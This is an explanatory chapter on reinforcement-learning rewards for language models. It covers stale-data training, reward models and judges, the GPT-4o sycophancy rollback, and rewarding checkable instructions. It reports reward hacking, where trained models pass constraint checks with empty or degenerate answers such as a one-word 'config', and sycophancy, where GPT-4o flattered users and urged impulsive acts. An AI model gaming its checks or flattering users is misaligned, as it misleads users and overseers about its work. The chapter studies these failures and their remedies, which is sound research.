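Importance weights can correct for drift in principle, but they work badly on long responses because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that such ratios make the gradient estimates much noisier as the delay grows, and that clipping them reduces the noise but can introduce bias.

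Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured the effect of stale responses by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics and discarding any response more than $k$ updates old. Larger values of $k$ slowed early learning, most clearly at $k = 8$.

A response's age is the number of updates that pass while the model writes it plus the number that pass while it waits for the trainer. Suppose version 10 of the model writes half a response, version 12 writes the other half, and the trainer uses it at version 15. Its average age is 4 updates, of which 1 comes from writing and 3 from waiting. The waiting is avoidable, since a backlog of finished responses doesn't make a busy trainer any faster.

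The PACE method discards responses when the backlog grows too large. Discarding the oldest first would remove many long responses, which tend to come from hard problems. PACE therefore counts the time spent writing a response less heavily toward its age if the newer policy still assigns similar probabilities to the text. It matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

How old the data can safely be also depends on how far each update moves the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics. They varied the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

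| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. A developer who doubles the interval should therefore roughly halve the learning rate. Among the unstable runs, a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. Some of these runs improved for a long time first, so a short trial that goes well is poor evidence that the settings are safe.

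Most of these settings had only one run, and collapse times could only be multiples of the refresh interval. Qwen3-8B, tested with a refresh every 16 updates, collapsed at the same three learning rates but took twice as long to do so.

The semi-online DPO run on mathematics refreshed its data every 100 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The product of these two numbers is about 30 times the level at which these GRPO runs collapsed. DPO may tolerate old responses better because its loss does not assume that the current policy generated them. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a larger constant in Adam, which makes updates smaller, so the comparison doesn't establish that DPO is more tolerant.

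Developers of large models have mostly kept the lag short or controlled it closely. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that accepts responses at most one training step old, limits each token's importance weight to between 0.2 and 5, and updates the generating machines' parameters even mid-response. *DORA* (2026) lets the developer set the maximum gap between versions. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) tracks the age of each token and filters responses by their share of recent tokens, because discarding a long response over a few old tokens would waste the computation used to generate it. Most large-scale training runs in mid-2026 were still synchronous, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

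## Why some skills resist direct reward

Refreshing the training data helps only if something can tell the better responses from the worse ones. For arithmetic, a short program can do this. For advice about whether to leave a job, almost nothing can. Four questions give a fair idea of how hard a skill is to reward:

- Can anyone say what success looks like before seeing the response?
- Can a program or a judge check for it cheaply and accurately?
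- Does the score cover everything the user wants?
- Does the evidence arrive in time for training to use it?

| Skill | Stated beforehand? | Cheap, accurate check? | Covers everything? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Nearly, apart from the explanation | Yes |
| Code | Mostly, as tests | Yes, for the tests | Not untested inputs or readability | Mostly, but some faults appear months later |
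| Instruction following | Partly, and differently for each prompt | Only for some requirements | Rarely | Mostly, but not for the user's purpose |
| Long factual answers | Partly | No, each claim needs looking up | Not relevance or omissions | Usually |
| Creative writing | Hardly | No, readers disagree | No | Yes, as far as readers can tell |
| Honest advice | Rarely | No | No, users may like bad advice | Often not |

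Even arithmetic answers take some care to check. The answers 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a verification library instead of requiring an exact match. They also left out synthetic problems because their reference answers could be wrong. A program can pass most of its tests and still be wrong, as in the hardest set that Venkatkrishna and colleagues used.

Factuality in long answers is hard to reward directly, even though each claim is true or false, because someone has to check every claim and there are many ways to turn the results into a score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares models trained for factuality by scoring each one's answers with the other methods' rewards. Training with a method called FactGRPO raised a model's average score on that method's own reward from −1.00 to 0.03. But the trained model scored lower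 than the untrained model on the four other factuality rewards, and three of these drops were statistically significant. On one of the four, the average fell from −1.15 to −3.39.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes creative writing as non-verifiable. A model judge can compare two stories, but training the judge is also difficult. Developers usually reward it for agreeing with a human verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge with poor reasons will be right about half the time by luck, and training then reinforces those reasons. This is much less of a problem in mathematics, where a bad argument seldom leads to the right number.

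Model judges can also be too generous. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of professional finance tasks, a model judge's scores correlated with human experts' scores at only 0.20. Giving the judge a detailed list of criteria raised the correlation to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the work.

### One request with four requirements

Instruction following is the most useful case to study because a single request can contain both easy and hard things to check. Suppose the owner of a cleaning company gives a chatbot this prompt:

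> Reply to Dana Reyes at Hartwell Dental, who has asked what our office cleaning costs. Keep it under 120 words, and warm but not pushy. If the client is new, omit prices. Notes: Dana hired us twice in a previous job. Hartwell has never used us. We charge £28 an hour.

The owner also wants Dana to book a visit, but doesn't mention it.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) divides requirements into hard constraints, such as exact length limits, which a fixed rule can check, and soft constraints, such as tone, which need someone to judge the meaning. The prompt to the chatbot has one clear example of each and two requirements that are harder to classify.

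| Requirement | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | The word count | Whether a subject line or signature counts |
| Warm but not pushy | Very little, perhaps exclamation marks | Nearly all of it |
| Omit prices if the client is new | Whether the reply has a pound sign or "28" | Whether Dana is new, and whether "less than your coffee budget" is a price |
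| Get Dana to book a visit | Nothing in the text | Whether the reply makes a visit appealing, which only Dana's response can confirm |

A program could therefore check the length and look for an obvious price. The reply "Thank you for getting in touch, Dana!" is useless, even though it passes both tests and is warm and not pushy.

Real models can get high scores in much the same way. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models can get full credit on code-checked benchmarks for responses with little substance. They also found that publicly released models that developers had trained on such checks met more constraints after the training but gave worse responses. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that rewarding simple constraints may push a model away from the main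 task.

### New criteria for every prompt

A checker for arithmetic works on every arithmetic problem, because success always means matching the reference answer. But the checks for Dana's email can't be reused for the next user, who may want a packing list without brand names or a summary that a ten-year-old can follow. A person or a model has to work out new criteria for each prompt.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effort involved. This benchmark of 842 instructions tests how well judges assess instruction following. The instructions average 5.4 constraints each, in seven categories that range from numbers and format to style and social situation. Language models drafted checklists for instructions that didn't already have one, and people then reviewed every checklist and corrected the errors.

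Constraints also combine in different ways. "Omit prices if the client is new" is a selection, because the correct content of the reply depends on a fact. Wen and colleagues found that judges did worse on selections and on chains of dependent steps than on single constraints or plain lists of them. A condition can also leave a case unspecified. If Dana counts as an existing client, it is unclear from the prompt whether the reply must include the price or may leave it out.

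### Requirements that conflict

Dana asked what the service costs, and the owner may not want the reply to tell her. Explaining why the company needs to see the office first would help, but it uses up words. Suppose the client is new and the chatbot writes two replies, one with 110 words that mentions the £28 rate and another with 140 words and no price. If they are equally warm and equally likely to get a booking, each meets three of the four requirements, so both score 0.75 if we count requirements met.

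Very different responses can get the same score by meeting different constraints, which *Rubrics to Tokens* calls reward ambiguity. Rewarding only responses that meet every constraint avoids this but can make rewards rare. If a model meets each of five constraints 80% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 33% of the time. With ten constraints this falls to 11%, and a weak model may get no reward.

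Wen and colleagues avoided deciding between such replies. In their benchmark, one response counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one, so the two emails to Dana would not form a pair. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but GRPO needs a score for each response, and those scores imply a trade-off between length and price even if nobody has considered it.

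In conversations, instructions from different people can also conflict. A company may use a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, to tell its chatbot never to discuss prices, and a user may then ask for a price. Wen and colleagues found that some judges failed to work out which instruction had priority.

### Why annotators disagree

Two careful annotators could disagree about whether Dana is a new client, because she has hired the company before but Hartwell Dental has not. They would then disagree about whether a reply with a price follows the instruction. Even if they agree on every fact, they may disagree about what counts as "pushy".

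Wen and colleagues hired 22 college students, who had to pass an exam, and had two of them judge each response independently unless a script could do it. Their first judgements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. In the finished benchmark, responses followed 74.6% of the constraints. If each annotator approved constraints at random at that rate, they would agree 62% of the time ($0.746^2 + 0.254^2$). A kappa of 0.67 then corresponds to agreement on about 87% of constraints. Because a response has more than five constraints, about half of all responses would have at least one in dispute if disagreements were independent.

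An inspector and further discussion settled these cases. Two annotators then reviewed every preference between responses. All of these preferences had already passed the strict rule that the winning response do at least as well on each constraint, but Wen and colleagues kept only the 71.2% that both annotators accepted. Annotators had to reject a preference if, for example, the losing response broke a rule less badly or was better written.

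### Verifiable or not?

Researchers disagree about whether to call instruction following verifiable. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes it as an ambiguous or "non-verifiable" task. Li, Wang and colleagues apply "non-verifiable" only to open-ended instruction following, while Yoon and colleagues write about verifiable instruction following, meaning benchmarks where code checks the constraints. Lanchantin and colleagues call instruction following an umbrella task that includes both verifiable and non-verifiable questions.

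The umbrella view fits best, but classifying each requirement is more useful than classifying the whole task. The email to Dana is partly verifiable, because a line of code can check its word count. A developer who labels the whole request "non-verifiable" may use a model judge for that check, even though code would do it better.

### What a single learned score misses

Developers usually handle mixed requirements with a reward model, whose single score can reflect tone, relevance and length, but nobody chooses how much each of these counts in that score.

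The training pairs largely determine the reward model's weights. If longer responses usually win, length is an easy pattern to learn because it shows up in every pair. A forbidden price may be a single token among 150, in one of the few training prompts that forbid prices, so the reward model probably learns much less about it.

Suppose the owner asks for a reply to Dana in fewer than 120 words, and the reward model has learnt to add 1 point per 100 words and 0.5 points for respecting a word limit. A 190-word reply then gains 0.8 points over a 110-word reply for its length and loses 0.5 for breaking the limit, so it scores 0.3 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this predicts that people would prefer the longer reply 57% of the time. That may be true of people in general, but the longer reply isn't what the owner asked for.

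This is length bias, which also made chat responses longer in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Style bias works the same way, but with headings, bullet points or a confident tone instead of length.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests how using reward models to choose training pairs affects instruction following. It samples two responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, uses a reward model or a prompted model judge to pick the better one, and trains on the pairs with DPO. The table gives results on IFEval, where a response passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, and InFoBench, which has more open-ended requirements.

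| What chose the better response | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Model judge giving one overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 |

Both reward models made the policy better at open-ended requirements and worse at exact ones. Skywork ranked fourth on the original RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so a poor choice of reward model is unlikely to explain the decline. On a looser version of IFEval, which tidies up responses slightly before checking them, the Skywork-trained policy scored 75.8, slightly above the starting model's 75.0. Some of the damage may therefore have been superficial, such as extra text or formatting around an otherwise correct response, though that would still matter to a user whose software expects an exact format.

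The model judge did worse than the starting model on both benchmarks, even though it had 72 billion parameters and its score was averaged over 25 attempts. Language models are weak at checking discrete properties of text, such as whether a response contains the letter R at least three times.

### RewardBench 2

Several benchmarks test reward models without training a policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In five of its six parts, the reward model is given four responses, only one of which is right, so choosing at random would score 25%.

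The parts cover factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether a response stays on topic) and ties. Ties are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong scores is larger than the gap between the scores of right answers such as "red" and "green".

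Malik and colleagues built the precise instruction-following part as follows:

1. Take 160 real user prompts and add one constraint to each, such as answering without the letter "u".
2. Have language models answer the prompts.
3. Run a program on each response to check the constraint.
4. For each prompt, combine one response that meets the constraint with three that break it.
5. Check by hand that meeting the constraint did not make the right response worse in other ways.

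The table gives some of the results from 2025. The average covers all six parts.

| Reward model or judge | Average | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit (Qwen, 72B) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| QRM (Gemma, 27B) | 76.7 | 37.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 86.2 |

Every model in the table did much worse on precise instructions than on focus. QRM nearly always picked the response that stayed on topic, but picked the one that followed the added constraint only 37% of the time. With 160 prompts, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4 points, so Skywork's lead over Gemini could be chance, but the gaps between focus and precise instructions are too large to be explained that way.

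These are also the easiest constraints to check without a reward model. A program supplied the labels, so the same program would score 100%. The low scores are evidence that a single learned score is a poor way to detect an exact violation, but they don't show how well reward models judge tone or purpose.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced the model at the top of the table and reported that earlier open reward models did poorly on most benchmarks. More recent general-purpose models still struggle without guidance. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge. It scored 45.0% on precise instructions and 88.6% on focus. They then had a model study 100 examples from each part of the benchmark and write a reusable guide to judging it. With the guide, DeepSeek's score on precise instructions rose to 76.1%, and the score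 of the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 30.0%, close to chance, to 42.8%.

Much of DeepSeek's difficulty was therefore a lack of guidance on what to look for. But the guide came from examples in the same benchmark, so it may mostly have taught the judge that the added constraint matters most there. Using 100 of the 160 prompts for the guide also left only 60 for testing.

Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six items in the safety part, the fewest of any part. In one, a user asks for a *Game of Thrones* script, and the response labelled as right refuses on copyright grounds, while the one labelled as wrong is harmless fan fiction. Another item is a request for a Big Mac sauce recipe, where the choice between a detailed answer and a concise one is a matter of taste.

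A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 is a better guide to how well it picks among sampled responses than to how well it works in PPO training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, and the average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The correlation was weaker for IFEval. In PPO training, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some with higher scores produced worse policies, because they came from a different family of models than the policy or had learnt from different kinds of prompts. A developer therefore can't rely on the leaderboard alone to choose a reward model for PPO.

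Ranking many responses is also harder than choosing one from four, and it is closer to what GRPO requires. In IF-RewardBench, judges rank about seven responses per instruction. The responses to each instruction come from the same language model to keep the writing style similar, and Wen and colleagues checked that length did not reveal the correct ranking. The table shows the Kendall correlation between a judge's ranking and the human preferences, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

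| Judge | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 0.133 | – |

Skywork-Reward-V2, the leader on RewardBench 2, was also the best specialised reward model here, but its correlation of 0.133 means it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. This result does not measure length or style bias directly, but it suggests that reward models detect little else that separates good responses from bad ones when length and style are similar.

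Even with a checklist, judges scored lower on detecting violated constraints than on recognising those a response had followed. Wen and colleagues measured the detection of violations with an F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the real violations and raises few false alarms. People scored 0.744, Gemini 3 Pro 0.681 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.496. All three scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on recognising followed constraints, but a judge that approved everything would get about 0.85 on this measure and 0 on violations.

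Judges did best on numbers and format, and worst on style and social situation, where they were also furthest behind people. Responses from stronger models were harder to assess, probably because they were better and more alike. If so, judging will get harder as policies improve, unless the judges improve too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Honest advice does badly on all four questions, and users' approval is a tempting substitute because it is easy to collect in large amounts. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The result was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, often by being too flattering or agreeable.

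OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

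The ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

This can happen even when no single signal is absurd. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the ratings signal scores them 0.3 and 1.0. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.52. At 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.58. The order changes when the weight of the ratings passes about 46%. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

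The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of OpenAI's pre-release test results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If the model had learnt to win approval, a test that measured approval would show an improvement.

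The best warning came from some expert testers, who had no metric but said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good scores and satisfied users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

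This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which described it as an early assessment. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the ratings signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. OpenAI said users' stored memories also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement about the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to confront a relative or quit a job can press thumbs-up within seconds but may not find out for months whether the advice was good. OpenAI noted that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

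OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but the signal arrives later and is harder to trace to a particular response. It also still measures satisfaction, and people can stay happy for a long time with advice that did them no good.

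## Rewarding the instructions that code can check

The word limit is the easiest part of the request for an email to Dana Reyes, because a program can check it without understanding the email. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks from dozens of such constraints and then used the same kind of check as a reward in online training. Models trained this way meet many more constraints, but their answers often get worse.

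### From a sentence to a function

A checkable constraint consists of a sentence with blanks, such as "Answer with at most {N} words", and a function that takes the response and the values of the blanks. In pseudocode:

```
function at_most_words(response, limit):
    words = split response at spaces and line breaks
    if number of words <= limit:
        return 1    (pass)
    else:
        return 0    (fail)
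```

The function for "no commas" is even shorter, since it only searches for one character. Both functions would pass an empty response, and neither takes the user's question as input.

To make a training prompt, a developer takes an ordinary request, such as "Explain how a heat pump works", and adds the sentence with N set to 100. The dataset stores the function's name and the number 100 alongside the prompt. During online training, the policy writes several responses, the program runs the function on each, and GRPO uses the results as rewards.

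*VerIF* (2025) compared code and a language model as checkers and found that code was better at checking length, format and keywords, while the language model was better on style and content.

### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular benchmark of this kind. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints drawn from 25 types. Some types set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and others require or forbid certain keywords. The rest cover features such as the response's language, capitalisation, bullet points, JSON format, closing phrase and absence of commas.

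Even these checks can give wrong results. If a user asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, an exact text comparison fails the response because of the asterisks that mark the bold. IFEval therefore reports both a strict score and a loose one. The loose score checks eight versions of each response, made by keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version passes. This prevents an opening like "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that is slightly too long, because removing a line shortens it.

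In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of IFEval prompts on the strict score, and Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43.1%. By 2025, GPT-5 had reached 95.9%, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They wrote ten variants of every prompt, for example by rewording it or changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and counted a success only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, and the small Qwen3-0.6B's score fell by 61.8%.

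Some of that fall comes from the stricter rule itself. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each variant would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures seem to cluster on particular prompts.

A model can also score high on IFEval because it was trained on the same 25 types of instruction. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for example, trains on a public set of 56,339 prompts whose constraints all come from IFEval's list.

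### IFBench and training on new constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar constraints. It adds 58 new constraint types, some suggested by users, to 300 prompts, mostly unreleased requests from WildChat. The constraints include putting an emoji after every sentence, writing two statements for every question, and starting words with successive letters of the alphabet. People checked that each constraint suited its prompt. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did well on IFEval, scored below 50% on IFBench.

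Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote IFTrain, a set of 29 constraint types for training, none of which appear in IFBench. They added these and the IFEval types to prompts from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The reward was a weighted sum of the constraints passed, and GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt.

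Further training of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its DPO stage raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. On IFBench's word-level constraints, such as the alphabet rule, its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. The skill therefore transfers to new types of constraint. IFBench's constraints are also harder, so the remaining gap between the two benchmarks is not due to overfitting alone.

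Other runs give clearer evidence of overfitting. Adding more IFEval types to the training mix raised the IFEval score but had less effect on IFBench. The numbers used to fill the blanks in the instructions also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

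Putting several constraints in one prompt also helped. Training with up to five or six constraints gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. A likely reason is that the policy's responses to prompts with one constraint soon all pass, and a group in which every response passes gives GRPO no training signal.

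Prompts with many constraints bring the opposite problem, since few responses satisfy them all. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO was given prompts with five constraints and met all five in only about 12% of cases. A modified version of GRPO, designed to keep a learning signal when successes are rare, reached about 20%. Most of the improvement was in format, punctuation and length. There was little improvement on constraints that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language.

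GRPO also applies one advantage to the whole response, so one stray comma counts against every sentence. *Rubrics to Tokens* trains a small model to predict which tokens are relevant to each constraint and adds a separate advantage for those tokens.

### GRPO and DPO on the same prompts

The same functions can label preference pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues had five other models answer prompts with up to five constraints. They paired a response that met all the constraints with one that didn't, which gave usable pairs for 31,751 prompts. They then trained Tülu 3 either with DPO on these pairs or with GRPO on the same prompts.

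| Starting checkpoint | Method | IFEval (strict) | IFBench (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO leads by 9 to 10 points on the constraint types used in training, but by only 1 to 3 points on new ones. With 300 prompts, differences that small could be chance. The comparison also changes both the algorithm and the source of the responses. The stored pairs lean towards easy prompts, because the five models tended to succeed on the same ones. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% had only one constraint to meet and 2% had five.

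*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed the difference in source by sampling from the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model scored 72.6% on IFEval before training, 71.5% after DPO on 64 samples per prompt, and 72.1% after fine-tuning on the samples that passed. After eight rounds of iterative DPO, its score was still 72.6%, while the full online system reached 83.7%.

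The iterative DPO result is surprising because semi-online DPO matched online training on mathematics in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to a shortage of usable data. The DPO runs needed both a passing and a failing response for each prompt, and only about a fifth of the prompts produced both.

### Passing the check with a worse answer

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also sets a minimum length and requires highlighted sections and certain keywords. An over-trained model replied by repeating the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task.

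General chat quality also fell. After the training that raised Tülu 3's IFEval score by 11 points, its win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 33.5% to 21.3%. Its knowledge and mathematics scores fell by only 1 to 2 points, so the model had mostly kept its abilities but used them less in ordinary answers.

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in five training runs, on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on checks alone raised the average share of IFBench prompts passed from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a model judge's rating of how well the responses answered the underlying request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The rating fell by 1.26 points even on prompts that the model had passed before training. One prompt was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The starting model passed with a good explanation, while the trained model passed with a one-word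 answer, "config".

Rewarding these instructions often produces very short responses, because short responses satisfy many constraints by default. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. The IFBench score rose by 16 points, while scores on two broader benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, fell by 1.8 and 0.8. Those drops are small, and the much shorter responses are stronger evidence of harm.

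The largest models can behave similarly. Yoon and colleagues' judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 with the judges.

However, some loss of quality is unavoidable on IFBench, because a few of its constraints require the model to repeat the request without answering it.

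### Remedies

Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. If a response earns a check reward $V$ above zero, its final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if the reward model's score is above } 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was about the average score. With one constraint, a response that passes gets a reward of 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor, and a response that fails gets 0 however good it is.

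| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Checks only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The reward model restored most of the lost chat quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Another way to combine the two rewards is to mix separate chat and checkable prompts in training, as Lanchantin and colleagues did with mathematics.

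Guo and colleagues instead give no reward unless a language model confirms that the response does what the user wanted, a test called IntentCheck. To measure hacking separately, they wrote trap prompts that invite a known shortcut. For example, a prompt may ask for a blog title in double angle brackets "like <<title>>", and a model takes the shortcut if it returns the placeholder itself. IntentCheck cut the share of trap prompts on which the model took the shortcut from 14.5% to 7.6%. The IFEval score was higher without IntentCheck, at 90.0%, so part of that score came from shortcuts.

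Yoon and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no judge. For a request $x$ and constraint $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that response $y$ meets the constraint, which the check estimates. The second is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone, which the check doesn't measure. Rewarding that likelihood directly fails because repetitive text is very predictable, so it would score highly.

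Their method, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), rewards a range of likelihoods instead. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, given only the request, normally set a floor and a ceiling. A response that falls within this range and meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1. A response below the floor gets the plain check reward, and one above the ceiling gets no reward. Though small, the bonus can be the only difference between the rewards in a group where every response passes.

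The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality (out of 10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks, KL penalty 50 times stronger | 23.0% | 3.98 | – |
| Checks and direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger KL penalty preserved quality only by preventing almost all learning. CALIF kept about a third of the gain in constraint-following on this model, and 43% on average across the five models, with no loss of quality. It also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on broader instruction-following benchmarks, while training on checks alone did so in 14. This is good evidence that checks can teach a more general skill if the reward also protects answer quality.

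Goldstein and colleagues added content requirements to the reward and used a language model to judge them. Responses no longer became drastically shorter, and scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench rose slightly instead of falling. But IFBench improved by only 0.8 points, so this method was no substitute for training on exact constraints.

### The latest IFBench scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs IFBench on new releases. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark, reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index. Ai2 described the benchmark as still unsaturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index because it no longer separated frontier models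 well enough. The top score has hardly changed since, with Grok 4.3 leading at 83.3% on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page.

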